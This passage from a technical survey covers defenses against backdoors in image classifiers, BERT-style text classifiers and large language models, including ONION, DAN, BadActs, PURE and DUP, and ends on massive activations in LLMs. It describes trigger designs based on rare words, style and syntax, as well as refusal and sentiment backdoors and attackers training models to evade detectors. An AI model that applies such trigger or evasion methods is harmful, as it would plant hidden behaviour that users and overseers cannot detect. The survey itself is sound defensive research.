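Pruning removes a neuron's normal function along with its response to the trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a way to move the triggered activations back to where the clean ones lie. If a trigger adds a fixed amount to the value entering a batch-normalization layer, adding the same amount to the stored mean cancels it. In the earlier example, a defender would raise the stored mean from 0.5 to 5.5. Li, Xiang and colleagues prove, for a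 simplified two-class network, that the more closely the triggered distribution matches the clean one, the more often triggered inputs get their correct label.

Their method, BNA, works as follows:

1. Search for a small change to clean images that sends them to another class. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor and gives an estimate of its trigger and target.
2. Add the estimated trigger to clean images and record the activations with and without it.
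3. Make a copy of the network and adjust only its stored means and standard deviations until the two sets of activations have similar distributions.
4. In use, run the original network first. If it outputs the suspected target class, run the corrected copy as well, and use the copy's answer if the two disagree.

The last step keeps most clean images away from the copy, which is meant only for triggered ones. With 1,000 clean images from CIFAR-10, BNA cut the ASR of a BadNet patch from 95.73% to 1.39%. Poisoned accuracy was 88.35%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.22% to 90.32%. On the chessboard trigger that defeated simple caps, BNA reached a poisoned accuracy of 87.83%, about 20 points higher than MMDF, although the two teams used different clean sets. A trigger that adds a wave pattern across the whole image was harder to undo. Its ASR fell to 1.58%, but the model classified only 33.57%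 of the triggered images correctly.

BNA could work in a network without batch normalization, because a defender can insert an adjustable layer. BNA also needs an estimate of the trigger, which is harder to get. The search for the trigger relies on small changes to pixels and a fixed list of classes, so it has the same limits as MMAC's margin search.

### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Transformers normally use layer normalization or a simpler variant, RMSNorm. BERT uses layer normalization, and Llama and Mistral models use RMSNorm. Both work on the hidden state h = (h_1, …, h_d) of one token at a time. Layer normalization computes

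m = (1/d) Σ h_i

s² = (1/d) Σ (h_i − m)²

y_i = γ_i · (h_i − m) / s + β_i

RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square:

r = √((1/d) Σ h_i²)

y_i = γ_i · h_i / r

In practice, a small constant prevents division by zero. The model stores the learned parameters γ and, for layer normalization, β, which are not averages of activations. During both training and use, it computes m, s and r afresh for each token and then discards them.

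The hidden state (−1, 7, −1, 7), for example, has a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 4 and a root mean square of 5. The table shows the result of each norm, along with two ways a trigger might change the hidden state. Every γ_i is 1 and every β_i is 0 throughout.

| Hidden state | After layer normalization | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 7, −1, 7) | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4, −0.2, 1.4) |
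| Ten times larger: (−10, 70, −10, 70) | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4, −0.2, 1.4) |
| Last value raised by 40: (−1, 7, −1, 47) | (−0.70, −0.30, −0.70, 1.71) | (−0.04, 0.29, −0.04, 1.98) |

Both norms remove any change in the activations' overall size before the next layer. When one value jumps, its normalized value rises only modestly, but the other normalized values change too. A defender who measures activations after the norm may therefore see much less of a trigger's effect than one who measures them before it.

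Suppose instead that −1, 7, −1 and 7 were one neuron's activations on four different inputs. Batch normalization would compute the same mean of 3 and standard deviation of 4, but it would also use them to update its running averages. It averages over examples and keeps the result, which is the difference that matters to a defender.

### Why language models do without batch normalization

Transformers for language have used layer normalization since their introduction in 2017, because batch normalization gave worse results. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *PowerNorm*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a German-to-English translation transformer, both with batch normalization, and measured how much each batch's mean and variance differed from the running averages in the first such layer. The differences stayed close to zero in the image classifier but were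 far larger in the transformer, with extreme outliers. The transformer's difference in variance also grew during training. A model that uses the running averages at inference will therefore often normalize its inputs with a mean and variance that don't fit them.

Transformers performed worse with batch normalization than with layer normalization. On two translation tasks, the transformer with batch normalization scored 34.4 and 28.1 in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the one with layer normalization scored 35.5 and 29.5. In these tests, only the part of the model that reads the source sentence used batch normalization. In models that predict the next word, batch normalization raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 53.2 to 60.7 on one dataset and from 20.9 to 27.2 on another.

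Shen and colleagues also showed that stored statistics can work in a transformer. Their normalization method doesn't subtract a mean, and it divides by a running average of the squared activations, which fluctuates much less than batch normalization's statistics. It beat layer normalization on all four datasets they tested. A model trained with it would store a partial record of its training activations, as one trained with batch normalization does, but the major open language models did not adopt it.

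### Statistics from a clean set

A defender can still measure the mean and variance of each activation in a transformer by running clean text through it. This supplies μ_k and σ_k in the formula for D_k, but the defender has no values for μ̃_k and σ̃_k. In the example, the defender would learn that the neuron has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean inputs, which could be true whether or not the model has a backdoor.

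The statistics become useful only when a triggered input arrives and the neuron's activation jumps to 5. BadActs, by Yi and colleagues, uses them this way. The defender therefore can't use them to inspect the model before deployment and has to examine every input instead.

An attacker cannot falsify fresh statistics by rewriting stored numbers, but statistics from a small clean set may be unreliable. Shen and colleagues found that averages varied widely even across batches of about 4,000 tokens. A clean set of a few dozen reviews could be just as unrepresentative, so a gap between its statistics and those of later inputs may reflect ordinary variation in text.

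Someone who has the suspect training data could try entropy-based pruning on a transformer, because the method doesn't use the stored batch-normalization averages. The transformer's neurons would need to have roughly bell-shaped distributions on clean text.

### Attention as a substitute

Another option is to examine the attention layers, each of which has several heads. For a given token, a head assigns weights a_1, …, a_n to the n tokens of the text, and these weights add up to 1. In a BERT classifier, the most important weights are those for the marker token that summarizes the text.

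Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, planted trigger words such as "bb" in a BERT model that classifies film reviews. In five of the 12 heads in the last layer, "bb" took more than 90% of the marker's attention. They measured this concentration by the variance of the weights,

Var = Σ (a_j − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

which is zero when attention is even and 1/n when it all goes to one token. With texts of 256 tokens, the maximum is about 0.0039. One of the five heads had an average variance above 0.0035 on triggered reviews but below 0.0005 on clean ones.

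Their defense, PURE, turns this into a test that needs only clean text. It removes the heads with the lowest variance on clean reviews, one by one, until accuracy drops below a chosen level. This misses heads that concentrate on particular words in clean text as well, such as one that focused on "bad". PURE therefore retrains the remaining model on clean text with an added penalty,

μ · Σ over layers l of λ_l · Σ over heads of ‖a‖

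where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector of attention weights, and μ and λ_l set the strength of the penalty overall and in each layer. The length is smallest when attention is even, so the penalty discourages any head from fixing on one word.

PURE comes closest to replacing the comparison of batch-normalization statistics, because it can pick out suspicious parts of a model before any trigger arrives, but its evidence is weaker. A head that spreads its attention evenly over clean text may just do little for the task, and healthy models can have such heads too. PURE also works on models that read a whole text and classify it, and its main measurement depends on the marker token. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tests six other ways of choosing which heads to prune. A gradient-based method did best against sentence-structure triggers,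 while two others did better against writing-style triggers, and a defender doesn't know which kind to expect.

A sentence-structure trigger has no single word to attract attention, so Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, measure how similar the attention heads are to one another. For a generative model, they take each head's attention from the generated tokens back to the prompt, flatten it into a vector, and compute the cosine similarity between heads, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions. They expected a trigger to draw many heads to the same tokens. In a Llama 2 model with a BadNet-style backdoor, the 99th percentile of similarity was 0.9149 on clean inputs and 0.9921 on triggered ones. With a sentence-structure trigger, it rose from 0.8854 to 0.9717. They measured only backdoored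 models, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from the backdoor and how much from the unusual text.

Their defense gives each head a safety score,

S = 1 − [α · (highest similarity to any other head) + (1 − α) · (relative importance)]

where importance measures how strongly the head's output affects the model's loss, and α balances the two terms. Training then pulls the attention of low-scoring heads toward the average of the high-scoring ones, and further training on clean examples restores accuracy. On a BERT sentiment classifier, this cut the ASR of a sentence-structure trigger from 94.16% to 15.66%, compared with 35.26% for PURE in the same tests.

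The method also works on models that write text. Jin and colleagues tested three attacks on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, with backdoors that made the models refuse requests or slant the sentiment of their answers. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 86–99% to 8–16% for refusal and 16–26% for sentiment. They suggest that slanted sentiment is harder to remove because its effect is spread across the whole answer and leaves less concentrated traces in attention.

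These are useful reductions, but the defense needs a triggered input to find the suspicious heads. It monitors incoming text and starts the repair when the heads become unusually similar. A defender who wants to check a downloaded language model before anyone uses the trigger can't get this evidence from clean text alone.

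## How do defenses for text classifiers pull hidden states back to clean values?

Defenses such as BadActs, built by Yi and colleagues, record a text classifier's activations on clean text, flag new sentences whose activations look abnormal, and clip those activations before the classifier chooses a label. BadActs can weaken triggers made of writing style or sentence structure, which defenses that delete suspicious words mostly leave intact. In its developers' tests, however, about a quarter of the triggered inputs still got the attacker's label.

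### Why deleting suspicious words is not enough

A trigger such as "mn" looks out of place in a film review, and a language model can spot it. The defense that Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed deletes each word of a sentence in turn and uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how the perplexity, or prediction error, changes. If p_0 is the perplexity of the whole sentence and p_i is the perplexity without word i, that word's suspicion score is

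f_i = p_0 − p_i

ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean sentences. In a review containing "frowns on mn more than a few faces", ONION removed "mn" and also the harmless word "screen".

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on a BERT classifier for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered sentences, and the attack success rate (ASR) among these was 18.12%. It missed the trigger in the other 222, and the classifier gave all of them the attacker's label. The overall ASR was 38.05%.

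Longer triggers are harder to detect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* that deleting one word of a multi-word trigger leaves the others in place and barely changes the perplexity. They used ONION as a detector, with a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean SST-2 sentences. It missed 17.43% of the sentences with a single rare word as the trigger and all of those with a whole sentence as the trigger.

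*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AttDef, which looks for words that have too much influence on the classifier, whether or not they read oddly. The method assumes that a trigger word contributes more to the wrong label than any other word. AttDef first screens the sentence with ELECTRA, a separate model trained to detect replaced words. If ELECTRA finds nothing odd, AttDef keeps the classifier's prediction. Otherwise, it traces the prediction back through the network to score each token's contribution, masks the tokens with high scores, and runs the classifier again.

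On SST-2, screening with ELECTRA reduced AttDef's average loss of clean accuracy from 7.39 percentage points to 1.77. But AttDef still worked much better against trigger words than against trigger sentences. It cut the attack success rate by 71.91 points for rare words and by only 22.63 for a fixed sentence.

Neither method has much it can use when the trigger is a sentence structure. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a paraphrasing model to turn "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The trigger is the new sentence's structure, a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. They chose this structure because, of the twenty that the paraphrasing model had seen most often, it was the rarest in the training data.

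Every word in the new sentence fits, and deleting "when" would make it less fluent, so ONION is unlikely to remove it. When preparing the poisoned data, the attackers also discarded paraphrases with very high GPT-2 perplexity, the same measure ONION uses. Against one defense, the structural trigger's ASR stayed above 90%, while the ASR of inserted triggers fell to about 50%.

Triggers based on writing style pose the same problem. An attacker can use a style-transfer model to rewrite a review in the style of the Bible or of poetry, and Chapagain and colleagues describe this attack as strongly resistant to ONION and PURE. Emotional tone can also serve as a trigger, and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports attack success rates of 98% to 100% on a set of news articles after ONION had cleaned the text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AttDef works only against fixed, inserted triggers.

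### Measuring distance from clean hidden states

Even a trigger that looks natural on the page has to change the activations, and Chen and colleagues built a detector, DAN, on this idea. It reads the hidden state of BERT's marker token, the one from which the classifier computes its label, after each of the 12 layers. The defender runs clean sentences through the model and computes, for each layer i, the average hidden state c_j of every label j and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For a new sentence with hidden state h, the distance from clean text is

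M_i = min over j of (h − c_j)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − c_j)

This is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the normal variation. Suppose a hidden state has two unrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the distance in the first coordinate but only 0.09 in the second.

The layer that best separates triggered from clean sentences depends on the attack. The table shows the AUROC of M_i on SST-2 at three layers. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a random triggered sentence is farther from clean text than a random clean sentence is. Guessing would give 50.

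| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 54.47 | 93.25 | 99.95 |
| Fixed sentence | 49.96 | 89.72 | 75.21 |
| Rare words, trained to survive retraining | 50.57 | 99.23 | 51.79 |
| Rare word, with only that word's input vector changed | 99.93 | 99.94 | 78.61 |

Checking only the last layer would detect the third attack no better than chance, so DAN uses all the layers. At each layer, it subtracts the average clean distance from the sentence's distance and divides by the standard deviation. The largest result is the sentence's score. With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean sentences, DAN missed an average of 0.77% of triggered sentences over four attacks, compared with 69.55% when it used only the last layer.

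Taking the largest score also makes DAN harder to evade. Chen and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty on the distance between triggered and clean hidden states. The distances shrank overall, but in some layers the triggered sentences still stood out. DAN missed 1.48% of triggered sentences when the trigger was a rare word and 10.16% when it was a fixed sentence.

These tests used only inserted words or sentences as triggers, so the results don't show how well DAN detects triggers based on style or syntax. DAN also can't correct the label after it detects a trigger.

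### Detection in BadActs

BadActs keeps the idea of comparing hidden states with clean ones and adds a repair. Sishuo Chen, the first author of the DAN paper, is also one of its authors. The detector replaces DAN's distances with a simple count of abnormal neurons:

1. Run the clean set through the model and record the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each neuron i in the layer outputs. This treats each neuron's clean activations as a bell curve.
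2. For a new sentence x, check whether each activation a_i(x) lies within three standard deviations of its mean.
3. Compute the share of neurons that pass. Yi and colleagues call this share the Neuron Activation State, or NAS.
4. Flag the sentence if its NAS is below a threshold chosen on clean sentences.

In symbols, for a model with L layers and hidden states of d numbers,

NAS(x) = (number of neurons with |a_i(x) − μ_i| ≤ 3σ_i) / (L · d)

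BERT-base has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, which gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 activations per sentence. That count implies one vector per layer. Yi and colleagues don't specify which token the vectors come from. The marker token, which DAN uses, would be the natural choice in a classifier.

If clean activations followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them would fall more than three standard deviations from the mean. A typical clean sentence would then have about 25 abnormal neurons and a NAS of 0.997. If a trigger pushed another 500 neurons out of range, the NAS would drop to 0.943, and a threshold of 0.98 would catch the sentence. Real activations follow a normal distribution less closely, and large language models have "massive activations" that no normal distribution describes well. But the defender sets the threshold from actual clean sentences, so it doesn't depend on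 the theoretical 0.27%.

BadActs's count is cruder than DAN's distance because a neuron 4 standard deviations from its mean counts the same as one 40 away, and an unusual combination of normal values doesn't count at all. But the count needs far less data. BadActs estimates two numbers per neuron, or 1,536 per layer. DAN's covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 separate entries, too many to estimate accurately from a small clean set. This may help explain why the simpler score did better in the tests by Yi and colleagues.

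### Learning narrower ranges

The three-sigma ranges are meant to include almost everything that happens on clean text, so clipping to them would leave much of a trigger's effect in place. BadActs learns a second, tighter pair of limits for each neuron. It adapts the objective of MMAC, the image defense that lowers caps while keeping the scores of clean images stable. In outline, BadActs looks for lower and upper bounds that minimize

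mean of (ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x))² + λ · (width of the ranges)

As in MMAC, g_c(x) is the score, or logit, for class c without clipping, and ḡ_c(x) is the score with clipping. The first term keeps the two scores close on clean inputs, and the second penalizes wide ranges. An objective that adds a weighted constraint to the quantity being minimized is called a Lagrangian.

Suppose two neurons both vary between −3 and 3 on clean text. The first hardly affects the label, so a defense can narrow its range to between −0.5 and 0.5 with almost no effect on clean predictions. If a trigger raises this neuron to 2.5, the value passes the three-sigma test, but clipping lowers it to 0.5. The second neuron helps the classifier tell praise from criticism. Narrowing its range would change the scores of clean reviews, so the bounds stay wide, and clipping leaves the neuron at 2.5 if a trigger raises it to that value.

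Clipping therefore works best on triggers that use neurons the task doesn't need. A trigger made of rare words may well use such neurons, but one made of grammar or style is more likely to act through neurons that also process ordinary sentences, and clipping has to leave those neurons a wide range.

BadActs first runs its detector on each sentence and keeps the original model's label unless the sentence is flagged. For a flagged sentence, the model clips its activations to the learned bounds and computes the label again. The new label can match the original, so a false alarm on a clean sentence often does no harm. MMDF, the image defense, instead rules out the original label for every flagged input.

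### How well BadActs works

Yi and colleagues tested BadActs on four datasets against four attacks, which used rare words, a fixed sentence, a writing style and a sentence structure as triggers. They poisoned 20% of the training data in each case. The NAS detector had an average AUROC of 95.80%, compared with 86.09% for DAN. After purification, the average attack success rate was 23.90%, compared with 71.23% for AttDef.

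BadActs reached an average poisoned accuracy of 73.71%, about 11 points below the 85.10% that models without a backdoor scored on the same kind of inputs. Even a perfect repair could not be expected to score much higher than 85.10%. Rewriting a review in another style can blur its meaning, and some of the remaining errors have nothing to do with the backdoor.

Some individual results are weaker than the averages. For the style trigger on SST-2, the ASR after purification was 57.68%. The task has only two labels, so the defended model still mislabeled more than half of the triggered sentences.

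Yi and colleagues also ran BadActs without its detector, clipping the activations of every sentence, and found that using the detector gave a better balance between clean accuracy and removing the backdoor. They also tested an attacker who trains the model to keep triggered activations close to clean ones, and they report that BadActs still worked. However, that test's figures for ordinary attacks match those from the runs without the detector, so it seems to have measured only the clipping. It leaves open whether such an attacker could evade the NAS threshold, which is the more obvious target.

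### A rerun by another team

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reran several of these defenses before presenting its own. The table shows its results for BERT on SST-2, in percent.

| Trigger | ASR, no defense | ASR, ONION | ASR, BadActs | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, BadActs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 | 38.93 | 37.83 | 90.72 | 82.40 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 | 93.75 | 53.86 | 90.28 | 71.35 |
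| Bible style | 81.69 | 83.63 | 45.55 | 89.90 | 76.88 |
| Sentence structure | 89.69 | 90.68 | 42.08 | 90.39 | 78.59 |

ONION did not reduce the attack success rate of style or structure triggers. BadActs roughly halved it for both, without information about the trigger type. But BadActs was no better than ONION against rare-word triggers, and it lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 19 points.

A loss that large is hard to explain if the detector flags only about 6% of clean sentences, because the other 94% should keep their original labels. The ASR for the structural trigger is also hard to explain. NAS missed 91.67% of the sentences with this trigger in the detection tests by Hu and colleagues. If the missed sentences had skipped the clipping, the ASR would have stayed above 80%, but it dropped to 42.08%. The rerun therefore appears to have clipped every sentence, and its clean accuracy is probably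 worse than the complete method would give. The complete method would also have hardly any effect on the structural trigger, because the detector misses most of the sentences that contain it.

With BERT, NAS failed to detect 60.20% of the Bible-style sentences on SST-2 but only 8.39% of them on Yelp, a set of customer reviews. The SST-2 sentences are shorter, about 19 words compared with 30, so they may contain fewer signs of the style. Missed detections could also partly explain Yi and colleagues' weak result with style on SST-2.

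The rerun also shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee that a defense catches most triggered sentences. On BART, another transformer, NAS had an AUROC of 94.64% for the rare-word trigger but missed 80.92% of the triggered sentences. If every triggered sentence were more abnormal than exactly 94% of clean ones, the AUROC would be 94%, yet a threshold that flags the most abnormal 5% of clean sentences would catch no triggered sentences. Averaged over three datasets, four attacks and four models, NAS had an AUROC of 94.58% and missed 32.54% of triggered inputs.

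### What "universal" means

Yi and colleagues call BadActs a universal defense. The evidence supports this in one sense, because a single procedure, with no information about the trigger, had some effect on triggers based on inserted words, inserted sentences, style and syntax. ONION and AttDef were designed for the first two. This breadth is an advantage because the defender doesn't know which type of trigger the attacker chose.

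This doesn't mean that the defense works equally well against all four triggers, or that it removes any of them completely. All four also change the text in ways that don't appear in the clean set. The Bible style is rare in film reviews, and the attackers chose the sentence structure because it was rare. If a tenth of the clean reviews had used that structure, its activations would have counted toward μ_i and σ_i, and the learned ranges would have had to include them.

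The objective compares class scores before and after clipping, so it requires a model that makes a single decision per input from a fixed list of classes. To protect a model that generates text, a defender would first have to choose a replacement for those scores.

### From clipping activations to retraining the model

Some later defenses use activations to guide a change to the weights, so the model doesn't need editing each time it runs. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) fine-tune image classifiers with a penalty based on displacements in activation space. They report that this also handles semantic triggers, which are meaningful features of a scene rather than added marks.

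DUP, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, does something similar for text. Its detector combines two scores. The first is a Mahalanobis distance like DAN's, but it uses a covariance estimate designed for small samples and only the three layers where clean hidden states separate most clearly by label. Using these three layers instead of all of them raised the AUROC from 76.54% to 90.34% for the structural trigger on BERT.

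The second score describes how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. DUP subtracts each layer's vector from the next one, stacks the differences into a matrix, and computes the matrix's singular values s_1, s_2, and so on, from largest to smallest. These measure how much the changes extend in each of several perpendicular directions. The score is

s_1 / (s_1 + s_2 + …)

The second score is 1 if every layer pushes the hidden state in the same direction, and 1/11 if the 11 changes are equally large and at right angles to one another. Hu and colleagues expect a trigger to make one direction dominate. The final score gives the second score a weight of 0.1 and the distance a weight of 0.9. Including the second score made little difference for BERT, but it raised the AUROC from 85.71% to 99.27% for the rare-word trigger on BART.

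DUP's detector missed 6.34% of triggered inputs, compared with 32.54% for NAS and 48.41% for DAN on the same datasets, attacks and models. DAN missed far more than in its developers' own tests, partly because half of the attacks used style or syntax as triggers. But it also missed 95.61% of the fixed-sentence triggers in BERT on SST-2, where Chen and colleagues had reported a miss rate of 0.27% for a similar attack. How visible a trigger is in the hidden states evidently depends a good deal on how the attacker trained the model.

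To repair the model, DUP makes a copy and adds a small set of trainable weights to it. It then trains only those weights to minimize

−λ_1 · (difference between the copy's and the original's predictions on flagged inputs) + λ_2 · (error on clean inputs)

Because of the minus sign, the first term trains the copy to disagree with the backdoored model wherever the detector has found a likely trigger. The second term keeps the copy accurate on clean text. Removing the first term left the backdoor in place, and removing the second made the model useless.

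On BERT with SST-2, DUP reduced the ASR to between 0.22% and 5.81%, depending on the trigger, with clean accuracy of about 89% to 90%. The ASR was in this range even for the structural trigger, although the detector had missed 43.97% of the sentences with that trigger. With DUP, what the model learns from the sentences the detector catches carries over to the ones it misses, whereas BadActs has to catch each triggered sentence separately.

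DUP still worked fairly well when the attacker trained triggered hidden states to resemble clean ones. The attack success rate rose from 5.81% to 12.28% for the style trigger and from 5.48% to 8.44% for the structural trigger. However, DUP needs triggered inputs before it can start, so it can't clean a downloaded model that no attacker has used yet.

Hu and colleagues also tested DUP on 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen, autoregressive models used here as classifiers. DUP reduced the ASR to 1.43% or less in all eight cases. Qwen lost more clean accuracy than Llama, dropping from 95.66% to 83.53% with the fixed-sentence attack.

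In that case, the ASR was exactly 0.00%, meaning that the model classified no triggered negative reviews as positive. This may be too low, because a clean classifier with 83.53% accuracy would normally mistake some negative reviews for positive, with or without a trigger. The trigger may now be making the model more likely to predict "negative". The training objective allows this, since it rewards disagreement with the backdoored model and never specifies the correct label for a flagged input. Adding the trigger to positive reviews would show whether this happens, but the ASR covers only inputs whose true label is not the target.

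## Can activations be clipped in a large language model without breaking it?

Clipping can probably work in a large language model, but the defender has to adapt the procedure used for text classifiers. Large language models normally contain a few enormous activations that they need to work properly. A clean range computed over all tokens would cut these activations down, yet it would still allow disturbances thousands of times larger than an ordinary activation. Defenders can avoid this by giving the affected tokens their own ranges or by clipping at a different point in each layer. Researchers already limit activations in working chat models for other purposes, but nobody appears to have published a test of BadActs, the classifier defense, on a model that generates text.

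### Massive activations and outlier features

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and is about 1,000 or more times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was about 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence were massive.

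Massive activations occur in fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the hidden state, and only at the first token of the text and the first period or line break. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", and LLaMA2-70B has them at some numbers in dates and years.

An outlier feature is a dimension of the hidden state that is large at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single value in one dimension at one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues used the definition of outlier features from Dettmers and colleagues (2022), which requires a dimension's magnitude to exceed 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these dimensions contained massive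 activations.

The separation is less clear in some other models. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found dimensions in GPT2-Medium whose activations were unusually large at every token and most extreme at the first one.

### Why the model needs them

Massive activations vary little from text to text. In LLaMA2-7B, over 100 long texts, the largest in magnitude averaged 2,556.8 (standard deviation 141.0) and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 (standard deviation 83.0). To test whether the model used them, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the computation as usual.

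Setting four massive activations to zero made the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B infinite on all three text collections tested. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same activations to their average values left perplexity on WikiText unchanged at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary activations also did no harm. The model's performance evidently depends on these values being large but not on their small variations, so they act like constant biases that training has stored in the hidden states.

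*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these massive activations arise. A token in an autoregressive model can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The attention layers therefore transform it in the same way whatever text follows. This pushes its hidden state toward one direction, and an early MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, greatly amplifies anything in that direction. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Later layers add their output to the hidden state without replacing it, so the large values persist until one or more late layers add values of similar size and opposite sign.

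Because of these values, RMSNorm gives the next layer almost the same vector whatever the first word is. For example, if a first token has activations of 2,557 and −1,507 in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and the other numbers are small enough to ignore, the root mean square is about 46.4. If every learned scale is 1, the two large values become 55.1 and −32.5, and an ordinary activation of 0.2 becomes 0.004.

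Many attention heads use this vector as an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere. If it gives a share p to the sink, its output is

p · v_sink + (1 − p) · u

where v_sink is the vector that the head reads from the sink and u is the weighted average of what it reads from all other tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues stress the first term, which is nearly the same at every token and so works as a bias. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, stress the second. They found that v_sink is comparatively small, so the main effect of attending to the sink is to shrink the contribution of the other tokens. The share p also varied from 20% to 95% between heads and tokens, which suggests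 a volume control that depends on context. The two accounts disagree about what the model gains, but in both of them, removing the massive activations disturbs the heads' output throughout the text.

### What a three-sigma range would do

A defender who applies the three-sigma rule from BadActs to a model that generates text has to decide which tokens to pool when computing each activation's mean and standard deviation on clean data.

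The following is a calculation from the published averages, not an experiment. Suppose the clean set consists of texts with 100 tokens each. Dimension 1415 averages 2,557 at the first token, with a standard deviation of 141, and is near zero at the other 99. Pooled over all tokens, its mean is about 25.6 and its variance is

0.01 · 141² + 0.01 · 0.99 · 2,557² ≈ 64,900

The standard deviation is therefore about 255, and the three-sigma range runs from −739 to 790. The table compares this with separate statistics for the first token, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 at the other tokens, which is typical of activations in LLaMA2-7B.

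| Statistics | Range at the first token | Range at other tokens | Needed value of 2,557 becomes | Disturbance of 700 at a later token becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled over all tokens | −739 to 790 | −739 to 790 | 790 | 700 |
| Separate for the first token | 2,134 to 2,980 | −1.5 to 1.5 | 2,557 | 1.5 |

Clipping to the pooled range cuts the massive activation, which the model needs, by more than two thirds. Yet a trigger could still raise the same dimension at any later token to 3,500 times the median magnitude, and that value would not be clipped. Clipping with separate statistics leaves the massive activation unchanged and removes nearly all of the disturbance.

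The pooled range also depends on the length of the clean texts. If a value M occurs at one token in n and the dimension is otherwise near zero, the upper limit is about

M · (1/n + 3 · √((1/n)(1 − 1/n)))

With 10 tokens per text, the limit equals M and clipping does no damage. With 100 tokens, the limit is 31% of M, and with 4,096 tokens it is less than 5%, or about 120 in this example. Two defenders could compute very different ranges for the same healthy model if one used short questions and the other long documents. Outlier features are less of a problem, because a value that occurs at a tenth or more of all tokens fits inside its own pooled range.

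The harm from clipping to the pooled range is less certain than the zeroing experiment suggests. The same rule would cut the other massive activation from −1,507 to about −466, also 31% of its original size. RMSNorm's output depends only on the activations' relative sizes, so the next layer would still receive about 55.1 and −32.5 for the two massive activations, while an ordinary activation of 0.2 would become 0.014 instead of 0.004. The attention sink might therefore survive. But the late layers that normally cancel the massive activations would still subtract about the full 2,557 from the remaining 790, leaving an error of about −1,767 unless the defender clips there as well. It would take an experiment to determine how these two effects balance.

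The clipping limits that BadActs learns might work better, because the learning step could widen the range to include the first token's large value. But if the same limits apply to that dimension at every token, widening them to 2,557 for the first token would also let through any disturbance up to 2,557 at all the others.

### Which models have them, and how large they are

Massive activations are still common in recent models, but their size varies widely. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts and reports that 20 have massive activations as defined by Sun, Chen and colleagues. For two of those 20, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B, the listed values are only 59 and 742 times the median, so 18 is the safer count.

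The table shows some of these values. Each median comes from the hidden state that contains the large activation.

| Model | Large activation | Median magnitude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,625 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,849 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,616 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,104 |
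| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 |

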